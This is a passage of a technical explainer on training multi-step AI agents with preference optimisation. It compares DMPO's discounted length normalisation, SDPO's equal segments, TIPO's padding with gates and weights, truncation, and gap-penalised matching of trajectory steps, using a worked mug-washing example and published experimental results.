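The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The idea of limiting occupancy comes from imitation learning, where it encourages an agent that has strayed from the expert's path to return to it, whereas a limit on action probabilities gives little guidance in situations the expert never encountered.

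The best solution for the new goal has the same form as before, and rearranging it gives the reward:

$$r(h,a) = \beta \log \frac{d^{*}(h,a)}{d^{\text{ref}}(h,a)} + \beta \log Z$$

The partition function $Z$ is now one number for all histories, so $\beta \log Z$ is a constant added to every step's reward. A plain sum would leave it multiplied by the difference in length. Shi and colleagues therefore compare discounted averages:

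$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^{N}} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \gamma^{t-1} r_t^+ - \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^{M}} \sum_{t=1}^{M} \gamma^{t-1} r_t^-$$

The weights on each side add up to 1, so the constant cancels.

It remains to express occupancy through the model's actions. The probability of reaching a history and taking an action there is the product of all action probabilities so far and the environment's own probabilities, which cancel as before. This leaves

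$$\log \frac{d^{\pi_\theta}(h_t,a_t)}{d^{\text{ref}}(h_t,a_t)} = \ell_1 + \ell_2 + \cdots + \ell_t$$

The first step's log-ratio appears in every term of the average, and the last step's appears in only one. Collecting the terms gives the DMPO loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \sum_{t=1}^{N} \phi(t,N)\, \ell_t^+ - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{M} \phi(t,M)\, \ell_t^- \right), \qquad \phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^{t-1}\left(1-\gamma^{T-t+1}\right)}{1-\gamma^{T}}$$

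*LiteCoder-Terminal* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the weight in this form. The original DMPO paper omits the factor $\gamma^{t-1}$, but both its derivation and its statement that DMPO reduces to single-turn DPO as $\gamma$ approaches zero require that factor.

For the mug example, the rules give these weights to the log-ratios, with the preferred run first in each pair of numbers:

| Position | Preferred run | Rejected run | Sum | Average | DMPO, $\gamma$ near 1 |
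|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to table | go to table | 1 / 1 | 0.20 / 0.17 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 2 | take mug | take mug | 1 / 1 | 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.80 / 0.83 |
| 3 | wash mug | look around | 1 / 1 | 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.60 / 0.67 |
| 4 | go to shelf | look around | 1 / 1 | 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.40 / 0.50 |
| 5 | place mug | go to shelf | 1 / 1 | 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.20 / 0.33 |
| 6 | | place mug | – / 1 | – / 0.17 | – / 0.17 |
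| Total | | | 5 / 6 | 1 / 1 | 3.0 / 3.5 |

DMPO removes the constant but not every effect of length, since the weights on the longer, rejected run still add up to more than those on the chosen run. If all log-ratios drift downwards together, the rejected run's weighted sum falls further. A smaller $\gamma$ narrows the gap between the weight totals. At $\gamma = 0.5$, they are 1.84 for the chosen run and 1.90 for the rejected run.

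The emphasis on early steps suits tasks in which the first mistake ruins everything that follows. But of the steps after the split in the mug example, the harmless first "look around" gets the most blame and placing the dirty mug gets the least.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the derivation. Each history contains all the earlier ones, so an agent can't reach a late history more often without also reaching those earlier histories more often. The formula for the best solution ignores this constraint and may describe behaviour that no agent could produce. They regard the loss as a good approximation.

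*SDPO* also objects that DMPO counts the discount twice, because the occupancy measure already contains it and DMPO discounts the rewards again. It further argues that DMPO introduces length normalisation heuristically, without a rigorous proof that the preference model allows it.

The lack of a proof for normalisation is the more serious problem. Dividing by length changes the assumption about how annotators choose, from comparing total rewards to comparing average rewards. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma$ near 1, a success in 5 steps scores 0.20 and a success in 14 steps scores 0.07. The model then predicts a weaker preference over failure for the longer success than for the shorter one, although a person who cares only about success would prefer both equally strongly.

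### Equal segments in SDPO

*SDPO* keeps the occupancy constraint, drops the discount and compares segments with the same number of turns. The constant then cancels in a plain sum:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \sum_{t=e}^{e+k} \left( \ell_t^+ - \ell_t^- \right) \right)$$

Here $e$ is the turn at which the rejected conversation went wrong, and $k$ sets the length of the segment. The formula compares the two segments without requiring their turns to correspond.

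The method trains agents for SOTOPIA, a test of simulated social situations in which, for example, one character tries to persuade another to go camping. GPT-4o first identifies an important turn that the agent could have handled better. The agent then restarts five times from just before that turn, and the best resulting conversation becomes the preferred one. GPT-4o selects the segment that made the difference, and the method pairs it with an equally long segment from the rejected conversation. Three of the authors checked the error locations in 40 pairs and on average judged 27.3 correct, 10.7 ambiguous and 2.0 wrong.

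Of 1,019 pairs, 909 use three-turn segments, counting the other speaker's reply, and 845 cut off later turns. Cutting these turns removes pleasantries, but the segment length comes from the preferred conversation and may not fit the rejected one. According to the paper, rejected segments can include turns without errors and miss turns with errors. In the two mug runs, this method would compare a three-step segment starting at "wash mug" with "look around", "look around" and "go to shelf", and would cut off the step that put the dirty mug on the shelf.

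Ordinary DPO avoids this loss, since it can compare remainders of different lengths as long as both continue to the end of the run.

### What the experiments found

Shi and colleagues tested DMPO in 2024 on models that are now old. In one setting, they kept failed runs full of repeated actions or meaningless words as rejected trajectories. With Llama-2-7B, DMPO scored higher than DPO on WebShop (0.666 versus 0.641) but lower on familiar types of ALFWorld task (0.433 versus 0.474). With Mistral-7B, most differences were about 0.01 or less.

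With the degenerate runs removed, DMPO scored 0.724 on familiar tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Song and colleagues' whole-run DPO scored 0.685. The two were nearly level on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks and in WebShop.

The strongest evidence for DMPO comes from a test that grouped the noisy rejected runs by length. DPO's performance on ScienceWorld fell quickly as these runs grew longer, while DMPO's stayed fairly stable. The paper attributes this to length normalisation, but DMPO also gives little weight to late steps, where long degenerate runs probably contain much of their nonsense. A smaller $\gamma$ worked better with noisy data and a larger one with clean data, which suggests that the heavier weight on early steps explains at least part of the result.

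*SDPO*'s experiments found almost no difference between DMPO and the plain sum. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model talking to a copy of itself, DMPO scored 8.28 out of 10 for achieving the character's goal, and whole-run DPO scored 8.29. *SDPO* scored 8.56. The paper also varied the number of turns in each segment:

| Rejected turns | Preferred turns | Goal score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 7.81 |
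| 1 | 1 | 7.95 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 |
| Same as preferred | Chosen by GPT-4o | 8.56 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.77 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.07 |
| 3 | 1 | Training collapsed |
| 5 | 3 | Training collapsed |
| All after the error | All after the error | 8.19 |

The paper attributes the poor results of unequal segments to a partition function that does not cancel. However, both collapses occurred when the rejected segment was longer, so the cause may instead be that training lowered the probability of more actions than it raised. Comparing everything after the error did better than any of the unequal segments, as the derivation of ordinary DPO would suggest. Each score comes from a single test, so small differences mean little.

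Jung and colleagues tested DMPO's weights on data with consistent differences in length. Adding the weights to DPO lowered the rate of correct follow-up questions from 0.806 to 0.778 and left the rate of correct refusals at 0.870. They suggest that early steps matter less in their benchmark because it evaluates each turn separately, so errors don't accumulate. They then divided each weight by the sum of the weights in its run, which removes the remaining imbalance between totals such as 3.0 and 3.5. The rate for follow-up questions rose to 0.833, and to 0.917 when they also required a minimum margin between the two sides. The rate for refusals did not improve with the division. These figures also come from single training runs.

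Peng and colleagues (2026) used DMPO to train a 4-billion-parameter command-line agent on preference pairs from 602 artificial tasks. Its success rate rose from 4.78% to 6.10% on Terminal Bench 2.0 and from 21.5% to 23.0% on Terminal Bench Pro, but fell from 14.69% to 14.38% on the original Terminal Bench. There was no plain DPO run for comparison, so the gains could come from preference training in general.

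Newer base models have changed the scores far more than the choice between sum and average. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that whole-run DPO scores 72.4 on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks with Llama-2-7B and 86.6 with Qwen2.5-7B. The paper's score for DMPO with Llama-2, 55.0, matches the one from Shi and colleagues' test with degenerate rejected runs, in which plain DPO scored only 54.0, so it is weak evidence that DMPO is far behind whole-run DPO.

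## Padding the shorter trajectory

Padding the shorter run with empty steps lets a trainer compare two runs position by position, for example to give a privacy-related action more weight than the routine taps around it. The result depends on where the empty steps go and whether the loss treats them as actions.

### Masked tokens and placeholder steps

Training software already pads its data for a reason unrelated to matching steps. It processes several texts at once as a rectangular block, so it fills out the shorter ones with meaningless tokens. Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage*, a guide to the training library TRL, describes padding every sequence to the length of the longest in its batch. These tokens use memory, but the model learns nothing from them because the loss ignores every position with a special label (−100 by default), as Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* explains.

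A placeholder is an artificial step with its own text, such as "no action". If the loss includes this text, training changes the probability that the model writes it at that point, as it would for any real action.

In theory, a placeholder after the end of a run should have no effect. If a finished run stays forever in a state without reward, doing nothing is the only option there, so the trained model and the reference model both give it probability 1, and its log-ratio is zero. But a language model writing the next action from a history can also write other actions. It gives "no action" some small probability, which training can change.

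When an action's probability is very small, its log-ratio can change a lot with little effect on behaviour. Suppose the reference model gives "no action" a probability of one in a million and training raises this to one in a thousand, for a log-ratio of 6.9. With $\beta = 0.1$, this alone raises the probability of the label at that position from 50% to 67%, though the agent would still choose a real action 999 times out of 1,000. If the placeholder is on the rejected side, lowering its probability from one in a million to one in a billion has the same effect on the loss and almost none on behaviour. In both cases, the model can partly fit the label without learning anything about the real action on the other side.

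### Padding at the end or at the point of divergence

With $T$ as the length of the longer run, the simplest padded loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \sigma\left( \beta \ell_t^+ - \beta \ell_t^- \right)$$

In the mug example, the preferred run is one step short. The trainer can add the placeholder at the end or at position 3, where the runs diverge:

| Position | Preferred run, padded at the end | Preferred run, padded at divergence | Rejected run |
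|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to table | go to table | go to table |
| 2 | take mug | take mug | take mug |
| 3 | wash mug | no action | look around |
| 4 | go to shelf | wash mug | look around |
| 5 | place mug | go to shelf | go to shelf |
| 6 | no action | place mug | place mug |

End padding pairs "go to shelf" with "look around" and "place mug" with "go to shelf". The actions in each pair come from different stages of the task only because one agent was a step ahead. Padding at the point where the runs diverge lines up their last two actions.

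At the start of training, this makes less difference than the table suggests. The gradient at position $t$ has weight $\sigma(\beta \ell_t^- - \beta \ell_t^+)$, which is 0.5 at every position while the model and the reference model are identical. The first update therefore raises the log-probability of every real action in the preferred run and lowers that of every action in the rejected run, all with the same weight, regardless of how the actions are matched. Apart from the placeholder, this update is the same as in whole-run DPO.

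The two arrangements give different results once the model begins to fit some positions better than others. If a model ignores the history and has a single score for each action, end padding rewards it for ranking "go to shelf" above "look around", "place mug" above "go to shelf", and "no action" above "place mug". The loss keeps falling as the gaps between these scores widen, so the model learns that later actions are better than earlier ones and that doing nothing is better still. With padding at the divergence, such a model would learn nothing from positions 5 and 6, because both sides have the same action there. A real model uses the history and can avoid this general ranking, but it has to learn to do so from the same few pairs.

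Padding at the divergence breaks up the one informative comparison here between steps with the same history, "wash mug" and the first "look around". The placeholder takes the position of "wash mug", which is then paired with the second "look around". Inserting the placeholder one position later, after "wash mug", would keep that comparison and still line up the endings. The instruction to pad where the runs diverge doesn't settle such choices, so a person or a model has to make them case by case unless an explicit gap penalty determines them.

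Lining up the endings does not make them comparable either. At position 6, one agent places a clean mug and the other a dirty one, so the residual partition term remains. The trainer should also keep the placeholder out of the histories of later steps, because otherwise the model trains on records with a "no action" line that it will never see in use.

### How TIPO pads, weights and gates

The most developed padding method is TIPO (trajectory induced preference optimisation), which Lin and colleagues designed for their phone data. Eight annotators spent around 320 hours recording the data, which consists of 302 runs with about 8,200 steps in total. Each step includes a screenshot, the structure of the screen, the exact command and a short description of the action. A second annotator checked every run, and each pair of runs had to contain at least one action that distinguishes the privacy-first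 user from the convenience-first one.

A language model helps find where the two runs diverge, and people check its output. The method then inserts "no_action" steps into the shorter run until both are the same length. Lin and colleagues justify this padding by saying that DPO-style training needs runs of equal length. That is true of a position-by-position comparison but not of ordinary DPO.

Choosing where to insert placeholders takes judgement because privacy can affect a run in several places. A cautious user might open a private browsing window near the start and clear the history at the end. A single block of placeholders at the first divergence would align one of these actions correctly but misalign the other.

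TIPO adds two factors to the comparison at each position. In the notation used here, and leaving aside normalisation, the loss has the form

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\, w_t \log \sigma\left( \beta \ell_t^+ - \beta \ell_t^- \right)$$

The preference-intensity weight $w_t$ is larger at steps with actions that hand-written scores mark as important for privacy, so routine steps dilute their effect less. The gate $g_t$ is 0 when the preferred side is a placeholder and 1 otherwise, which is meant to stop the model from learning the placeholder as a preference.

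The gradient at one position is

$$\nabla L_t = -\beta\, g_t\, w_t\, \sigma\left( \beta \ell_t^- - \beta \ell_t^+ \right) \left[ \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t^+ \mid h_t^+) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t^- \mid h_t^-) \right]$$

When the gate closes, the whole expression is zero, so training no longer raises the probability of "no action", but it also no longer lowers the probability of the real action paired with it.

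In the mug example, the placeholder's position determines which step gets no blame. With padding at the divergence, it is the harmless first "look around", while with end padding it is "place mug", the action that put a dirty mug on the shelf. If the mug had been clean, the looking around would be the only reason for the preference, and with padding at the divergence the gate would remove half of the evidence against it.

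The gate also affects training differently for the two kinds of user. Suppose the privacy-first run ends with "log out" and the convenience-first run has a placeholder at that step. When the agent trains for the privacy-first user, "log out" is preferred, so the gate is open and the action becomes more likely. When it trains for the convenience-first user, the placeholder is preferred, so the gate closes. Training therefore does not directly teach the agent to skip logging out for the convenience-first user, although it directly teaches it to log out for the privacy-first user.

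Closing the gate for placeholders on either side would remove this asymmetry, but the agent would then not learn to log out. The open gate is useful when the rejected run is short because it skipped a step. If the agent had taken the mug and put it on the shelf without washing it, a placeholder would be paired with "wash mug", and the loss would raise the probability of washing.

A trainer could instead mask only the placeholder's log-ratio and keep the real action's. The position would still contribute $-\log \sigma(-\beta \ell_t^-)$ to the loss, which lowers the probability of the unwanted action without teaching the model to write "no action". Whole-run DPO does much the same thing without a placeholder, since the extra steps remain in the longer trajectory's sum.

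### What the TIPO experiments show

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads text and images, to plan the steps of a task. All versions first learned to imitate the recorded runs, and all but the supervised baseline then trained on the preference pairs. The main measure, compliance, is the average of two scores. The first is how well the agent reproduces the protective actions of a reference run when serving a privacy-first user, and the second is how well it reproduces the convenience actions when serving a convenience-first user. Persona distinction is the share of tasks in which the agent's two runs differ in the intended way.

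| Training | Privacy-first score | Convenience-first score | Compliance | Persona distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 35.60 | 38.12 | 36.86 | 59.26% |
| DPO | 28.20 | 35.67 | 31.94 | 59.26% |
| Gate only | 29.84 | 41.20 | 35.52 | 59.26% |
| Weights only | 40.54 | 37.32 | 38.93 | 62.96% |
| Gate and weights | 42.85 | 49.59 | 46.22 | 66.67% |

The test set appears to contain only 27 tasks. Every persona-distinction score is a multiple of 1/27, so 59.26% is 16 tasks and 66.67% is 18. The results by category also fit. Full TIPO scored 66.67% on browsing, 80% on account and file management, and 62.5% on transactions, and those rates give 18 successes in 27 tasks only if the counts are 4 of 6, 4 of 5 and 10 of 16. One task is therefore worth 3.7 percentage points, and the improvement over DPO is two tasks.

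The gains in compliance are larger. Adding the gate to the weights raised the convenience-first score by 12.3 points and the privacy-first score by only 2.3. This difference fits how the gate works. Privacy-first runs tend to have extra steps, so placeholders are mostly on the preferred side when the agent trains for a convenience-first user, and the gate should have the most effect for that user.

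This could also explain why the gate added 7.3 points of compliance with the weights but only 3.6 without them. Protective actions get high weights, and in convenience-first training many of them are paired with a placeholder on the preferred side. Without the gate, the weights would strengthen the preference for "no action" at those positions.

Placeholder noise is probably real, but the experiment doesn't show how serious it would be in other methods. The gate without the weights scored below supervised tuning, so removing the noise was not enough to make preference training worthwhile. The comparison also lacks DPO on the original runs of unequal length, which would show whether the placeholders caused the drop from 36.86 to 31.94. It doesn't test end padding either, so the benefit of looking for divergence points is unknown. The scores have no error margins, and a few tasks could change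 them noticeably.

A separate problem is that the weights depend on hand-written judgements of which actions matter for privacy, and the evaluation also uses predefined rules about privacy-related behaviour. A model trained most heavily on the actions the test counts should do well on that test. The improvement is still real, since the developers wanted those actions, but most of it may come from the added knowledge about privacy rather than from a better way of comparing runs.

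Compliance also doesn't measure actions that the user would not want. For convenience-first users, the score for unwanted protective actions fell from 46.67 with DPO to 15.71 with TIPO. But for privacy-first users, the score for risky convenience actions doubled, from 14.81 to 29.63. A privacy-first user might care more about that increase than about the additional protective steps. The ablation doesn't include these two scores, so it is unclear whether the gate or the weights caused these changes. The step success rate, which reflects general ability to carry out tasks, was almost the same for DPO (65.34%) and TIPO (65.60%).

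### Cutting the longer run instead

Truncation makes the lengths equal by removing steps from the longer run. It needs no placeholder, but it discards real actions. In the mug example, cutting the rejected run to five steps removes "place mug", so the record ends while the agent is still carrying a dirty mug to the shelf.

In a position-by-position loss, truncating the longer trajectory is the same as padding the shorter one at the end and closing the gate whenever either side is a placeholder. With end padding, TIPO's one-sided gate would be equivalent to truncation only when the rejected run is longer, because a longer preferred run would keep its additional steps in the loss.

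A trainer can also reduce the influence of the surplus without removing it. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, do this for single replies. They divide the longer reply into a part as long as the shorter reply and an excess part, and raise the token probabilities in the excess part to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Applied to the steps of a run with $n$ steps, the sum of log-ratios becomes

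$$\sum_{t=1}^{K} \ell_t + \alpha \sum_{t=K+1}^{n} \ell_t, \qquad K = \min(N, M)$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and $\alpha = 0$ gives truncation. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, quality on two chatbot tests rose as $\alpha$ fell from 1 to 0.5, then declined as it fell further. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 44.0% at $\alpha = 0.5$, compared with 40.2% under DPO, and its replies averaged 308 tokens instead of 393. The best value was 0.3 for an older Llama 2 model and 0.6 for Qwen2. Liu and colleagues conclude that the excess text contains information about people's preferences as well as a bias towards length.

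Another option is to sample from the longer trajectory instead of cutting off its end. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) argues that extra tokens can make DPO over- or underestimate the difference in quality, and down-samples the token log-ratios to correct for this. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the method reached 40.8% with the same Llama 3 model, only slightly better than DPO. In the mug example, random down-sampling would at least give the final "place mug" the same chance of staying in the loss as any other rejected step.

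Much heavier truncation can work for chatbots. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut both replies in each pair to a fixed share of their length and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the result with DPO. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 21.5% before preference training, 24.9% after training on full replies, 25.2% with the first half of each reply, and 24.9% with the first 40%. With the first quarter, it was 21.1%, no better than before training. Reward models trained on replies written by people also lost little when the replies were cut in half, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to machine-written text.

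Qi and colleagues warn that training on openings may improve test scores without bringing the model closer to what people want. A more basic objection for agents is that the first steps of a run are often routine, whereas the first sentences of a reply often show whether it is good. The first half of each mug run would include the trip to the table and taking the mug, plus at most one "look around" in the rejected run. An agent in a web shop can search sensibly for ten turns and then buy the wrong item. In the phone data, cutting the privacy-first run to the length of the other would tend to remove logging out and clearing traces, which happen after the task and may be the main reason for the preference.

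Truncation can also happen unintentionally. According to Hugging Face, its DPO trainer keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each sequence by default, counting the prompt and output together. In the ALFWorld pair described earlier, the model wrote about 120 to 130 tokens per turn, so the default limit would leave at most about eight turns of either run, and fewer once the observations are included. The two sides would be nearly equal in length, but the loss would omit the end of the successful run and most of the wandering in the failed one.

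## Matching steps with a cost for gaps

With padding, someone has to decide where the placeholders go, and two people may decide differently. Gap-penalised matching calculates which steps to pair instead. The trainer sets a score for pairing any two steps and a penalty, called the gap cost, for leaving a step unmatched. An algorithm then finds the matching with the best total while keeping the steps of both runs in order. It adds no placeholders to the data, because a gap only records that a step is unmatched.

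### Edit distance and its relatives

The simplest rule of this kind is edit distance, or Levenshtein distance. *Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time* (Backurs and Indyk, 2014) defines it as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. In the mug example, the distance is 2, because turning the preferred run into the rejected one takes one substitution ("look around" for "wash mug") and one insertion (a second "look around" after it). In the matching these edits imply, actions that stay the same or replace each other form pairs, and inserted or deleted actions are gaps.

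*Quadratic Conditional Lower Bounds for String Problems and Dynamic Time Warping* (2015) describes a general version of edit distance with separate penalties for a gap in the first run, a gap in the second run, a pair of identical symbols and a pair of different symbols. Ordinary edit distance sets these to 1, 1, 0 and 1. If the penalty for pairing different actions rises to 2, a substitution adds as much to the distance as a deletion plus an insertion. An alignment with the lowest total penalty then pairs as many identical actions as possible, and these form a longest common subsequence (LCS). The two mug runs, with 5 and 6 actions, have four actions in common in the same order (go to table, take mug, go to shelf, place mug), so the distance is 5 + 6 − 2 × 4 = 3.

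Needleman–Wunsch matching, which biologists have used since 1970 to compare proteins, works with scores instead of costs. Each pair of steps earns a similarity score $s(i,j)$, which can be negative, and each unmatched step costs $g$. For a set of pairs $A$ that leaves $U$ steps unmatched, the total is

$$S = \sum_{(i,j)\in A} s(i,j) - g\,U$$

Each step can belong to only one pair, and pairs can't cross. Since every pair uses up one step from each run, $U$ equals $N + M$ minus twice the number of pairs. The total is therefore also

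$$S = \sum_{(i,j)\in A} \big(s(i,j) + 2g\big) - g\,(N+M)$$

The last term is the same for every matching, so adding a pair improves the total only if its similarity is above $-2g$. A higher gap cost lowers this threshold, so the rule accepts worse pairs. Raising the gap cost for the preferred run alone, to leave fewer of its steps unmatched, has the same effect as raising it by the same amount for the other run, because the threshold depends only on the sum of the two costs.

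### Finding the best matching

The two mug runs allow 462 different order-preserving matchings, and the 14-turn and 50-turn ALFWorld runs described earlier allow about 48 trillion. Dynamic programming avoids checking them all by solving the problem for shorter openings of the runs first. Let $F(i,j)$ be the best score for the first $i$ steps of the preferred run and the first $j$ steps of the rejected run. The best matching of these openings must end by pairing steps $i$ and $j$, by leaving step $i$ unmatched, or by leaving step $j$ unmatched:

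$$F(i,j) = \max \begin{cases} F(i-1,\,j-1) + s(i,j) \\ F(i-1,\,j) - g \\ F(i,\,j-1) - g \end{cases}$$

The table starts from $F(i,0) = -ig$ and $F(0,j) = -jg$. With a score of +1 for identical actions, −1 for different ones and a gap cost of 1, the mug example gives:

| | Start | go to table | take mug | look around | look around | go to shelf | place mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −6 |
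| **go to table** | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| **take mug** | −2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| **wash mug** | −3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| **go to shelf** | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **place mug** | −5 | −3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The best total is the 2 in the bottom right corner. To recover the matching, the algorithm traces back from that cell through the moves that produced each value. It pairs "place mug" with "place mug" and "go to shelf" with "go to shelf", then reaches the cell for "wash mug" and the second "look around". Two moves lead to the value there, so the algorithm can pair "wash mug" with either "look around" and leave the other unmatched.

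The scores are equal, but only the pairing with the first "look around" compares two actions taken after the same history. A program that breaks ties arbitrarily may miss the one informative comparison in this example. A trainer can prevent this by preferring the earliest matching step, or by including the agents' histories in the similarity score.

The time needed to fill in the table is proportional to its number of cells, $N \times M$, which is 700 for the ALFWorld pair. Even matching the text of those two runs token by token would need only about 10.7 million cells. Computing the similarity scores will probably take longer than filling in the table, especially if a language model has to produce them.

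Computer scientists have long suspected that no exact method is substantially faster for long sequences. Backurs and Indyk derived this limit from the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about the difficulty of logic problems. An OpenAI algorithm from October 2026 refuted that assumption (discussed in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, 2026). Zhou's *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) recovers the limit from a different unproved assumption. Whether a faster method exists makes no practical difference for agent runs of tens or hundreds of steps.

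### What the gap cost decides

In the mug example, only two kinds of matching can have the highest total. Both pair the four actions the runs share. Also pairing "wash mug" with a "look around" gives a total of 4 − 1 − $g$, or 3 − $g$. Leaving the other three steps unmatched gives 4 − 3$g$.

| Rule | "Wash mug" paired with "look around" | All three steps unmatched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance (lower is better) | 2 | 3 | Paired |
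| LCS as a distance (lower is better) | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Score with $g = 0.25$ | 2.75 | 3.25 | Unmatched |
| Score with $g = 0.5$ | 2.5 | 2.5 | Tie |
| Score with $g = 1$ | 2 | 1 | Paired |

LCS counts only identical actions as pairs, so it resolves its tie by leaving the three steps unmatched.

A tuning parameter therefore determines whether training compares washing with looking around. When it is below 0.5, the matching contains only pairs of identical actions. The first two pairs cancel because the agents' histories are also the same. The other two compare carrying and placing a clean mug with carrying and placing a dirty one. They violate the same-history condition, which brings in the residual partition term. The matching leaves out the comparison between washing and looking around, which is the only useful one that meets the condition.

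A higher gap cost isn't always better. If the mug had already been clean, pairing "wash mug" with "look around" would teach the agent that one needless action is better than another. Leaving all three steps unmatched would be more accurate, but the label isn't enough to tell whether the mug was clean.

Which side of the threshold the gap cost falls on matters more than its exact value. Gap costs of 0.6 and 6 produce the same matching here. A trainer can run the algorithm with several values and inspect the pairs that change, because those pairs depend on the setting rather than on clear similarity.

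### Charging less for long gaps

If each unmatched step adds a fixed penalty, 36 unmatched steps add the same total whether they form one long detour or are scattered through the run. This can produce many ties when an agent repeats itself. For example, if a failing agent goes to the same cupboard ten times and the successful agent goes once, matching that one visit to any of the ten may give the same total penalty.

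An affine gap cost adds $o$ for the first step of a gap and a smaller amount $e$ for each further step, so the total for a gap of $k$ steps is $o + (k-1)e$. It favours matchings with a few long gaps. This suits trajectories where the agent made a single detour, but not those where it alternated between useful and useless actions.

The algorithm now has to know whether it is opening a gap or continuing one, so it needs three tables. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026) uses this form to compare reasoning steps in medical question answering. $P$ holds the best scores that end with a pair, $X$ those that end with an unmatched preferred step, and $Y$ those that end with an unmatched rejected step:

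$$P(i,j) = s(i,j) + \max\{P(i-1,j-1),\; X(i-1,j-1),\; Y(i-1,j-1)\}$$

$$X(i,j) = \max\{P(i-1,j) - o,\; Y(i-1,j) - o,\; X(i-1,j) - e\}$$

$$Y(i,j) = \max\{P(i,j-1) - o,\; X(i,j-1) - o,\; Y(i,j-1) - e\}$$

In the mug example, leaving the three odd steps unmatched creates a one-step gap in one run and a two-step gap in the other, for a total score of 4 − 2$o$ − $e$. Pairing "wash mug" with a "look around" scores 3 − $o$. With $o = 0.8$ and $e = 0.1$, leaving the steps unmatched scores higher, at 2.3 against 2.2. With a fixed penalty of 0.8 per unmatched step, the pairing would score higher, at 2.2 against 1.6.

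Some versions of the algorithm leave out the moves between $X$ and $Y$, so a gap in one run can't directly follow a gap in the other. The three odd steps in the mug example could then never all stay unmatched, and "wash mug" would be matched with a "look around" at any gap cost. A trainer who uses an existing library should check for this restriction, because it can override the chosen gap costs.

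### Measuring how similar two steps are

The matching can only be as good as the similarity score. The simplest score compares the exact text of actions. *CostBench* (2025), a test of planning with tools, measures the edit distance between an agent's actions and a reference path, then divides it by the length of the longer of the two. For the mug runs, the result would be 2/6, or 0.33. The division makes distances comparable across tasks but doesn't change which steps match.

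Exact comparison misses actions that serve the same purpose but are worded differently. *BLPO* (2026), a training method that compares actions across tasks, gives the example of picking up a remote control in one ALFWorld task and a CD in another. In WebShop, choosing the size of a blanket corresponds to choosing the colour of a shoe. The problem is smaller within a preference pair because both runs have the same task, but it still occurs if the kitchen has two mugs and each agent takes a different one. Exact comparison can also wrongly match different steps, such as placing a clean mug and placing a dirty one.

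A looser comparison gives partial credit when only the tool names match. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses an edit distance that adds 0.5 for a call to the same tool with different arguments, and 1 for a different tool, a missing call or an additional call. "Go to table" and "go to shelf" are therefore half alike, and so are a search for the right person and a search for the wrong one, although the wrong search may have caused the failure.

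Elkoussy and Perez use the distance $d$ as part of a reward, $e^{-d}$, for runs that follow a reference procedure. The distance counts edits without regard to their consequences. A run that skips the washing has a distance of 1 from the preferred mug run and gets a reward of 0.37. A run that looks around twice and then washes the mug has a distance of 2 and gets 0.14, though it completes the task. The distance makes up a quarter of their full reward, and the rest depends on the final answer and on compliance with explicit rules, which could correct such errors. Training a 4-billion-parameter model with the full reward raised accuracy by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5 on unfamiliar procedures, but these gains don't isolate the effect of the distance.

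Embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, can be used to match steps that say the same thing in different words. *The Shape of Reasoning* (2025) uses them to match a model's steps on competition mathematics problems to those of a reference solution, and penalises gaps. A likely weakness for agents is that sentences about the same subject can have similar embeddings even when they describe opposite situations, such as "the mug is clean" and "the mug is not clean".

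If an embedding similarity score is never negative, any positive gap cost puts every possible pair above the threshold, so the rule would always pair "wash mug" with "look around". The trainer has to subtract a baseline so that dissimilar steps score below zero and the rule can reject poor pairs.

*The Shape of Reasoning* traces back through the table from the highest-scoring cell instead of the last one. This avoids penalizing unmatched steps at the end, but it could be risky with preference pairs. In the mug table above, the highest score, 2, appears both at "take mug" and at the end. Starting from the earlier cell would match only the two opening steps and leave out everything that distinguishes the runs.

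A trainer can also compare the agents' memories. A common measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of words that appear in both memories divided by the number that appear in either. Comparing memories is closer to the same-history condition because it concerns the situation before each action. However, Jaccard overlap gives every difference the same weight. If two agents each remember 30 distinct events and share 29, the overlap between their events is 29/31, or 0.94, even if only one of them remembers washing the mug.

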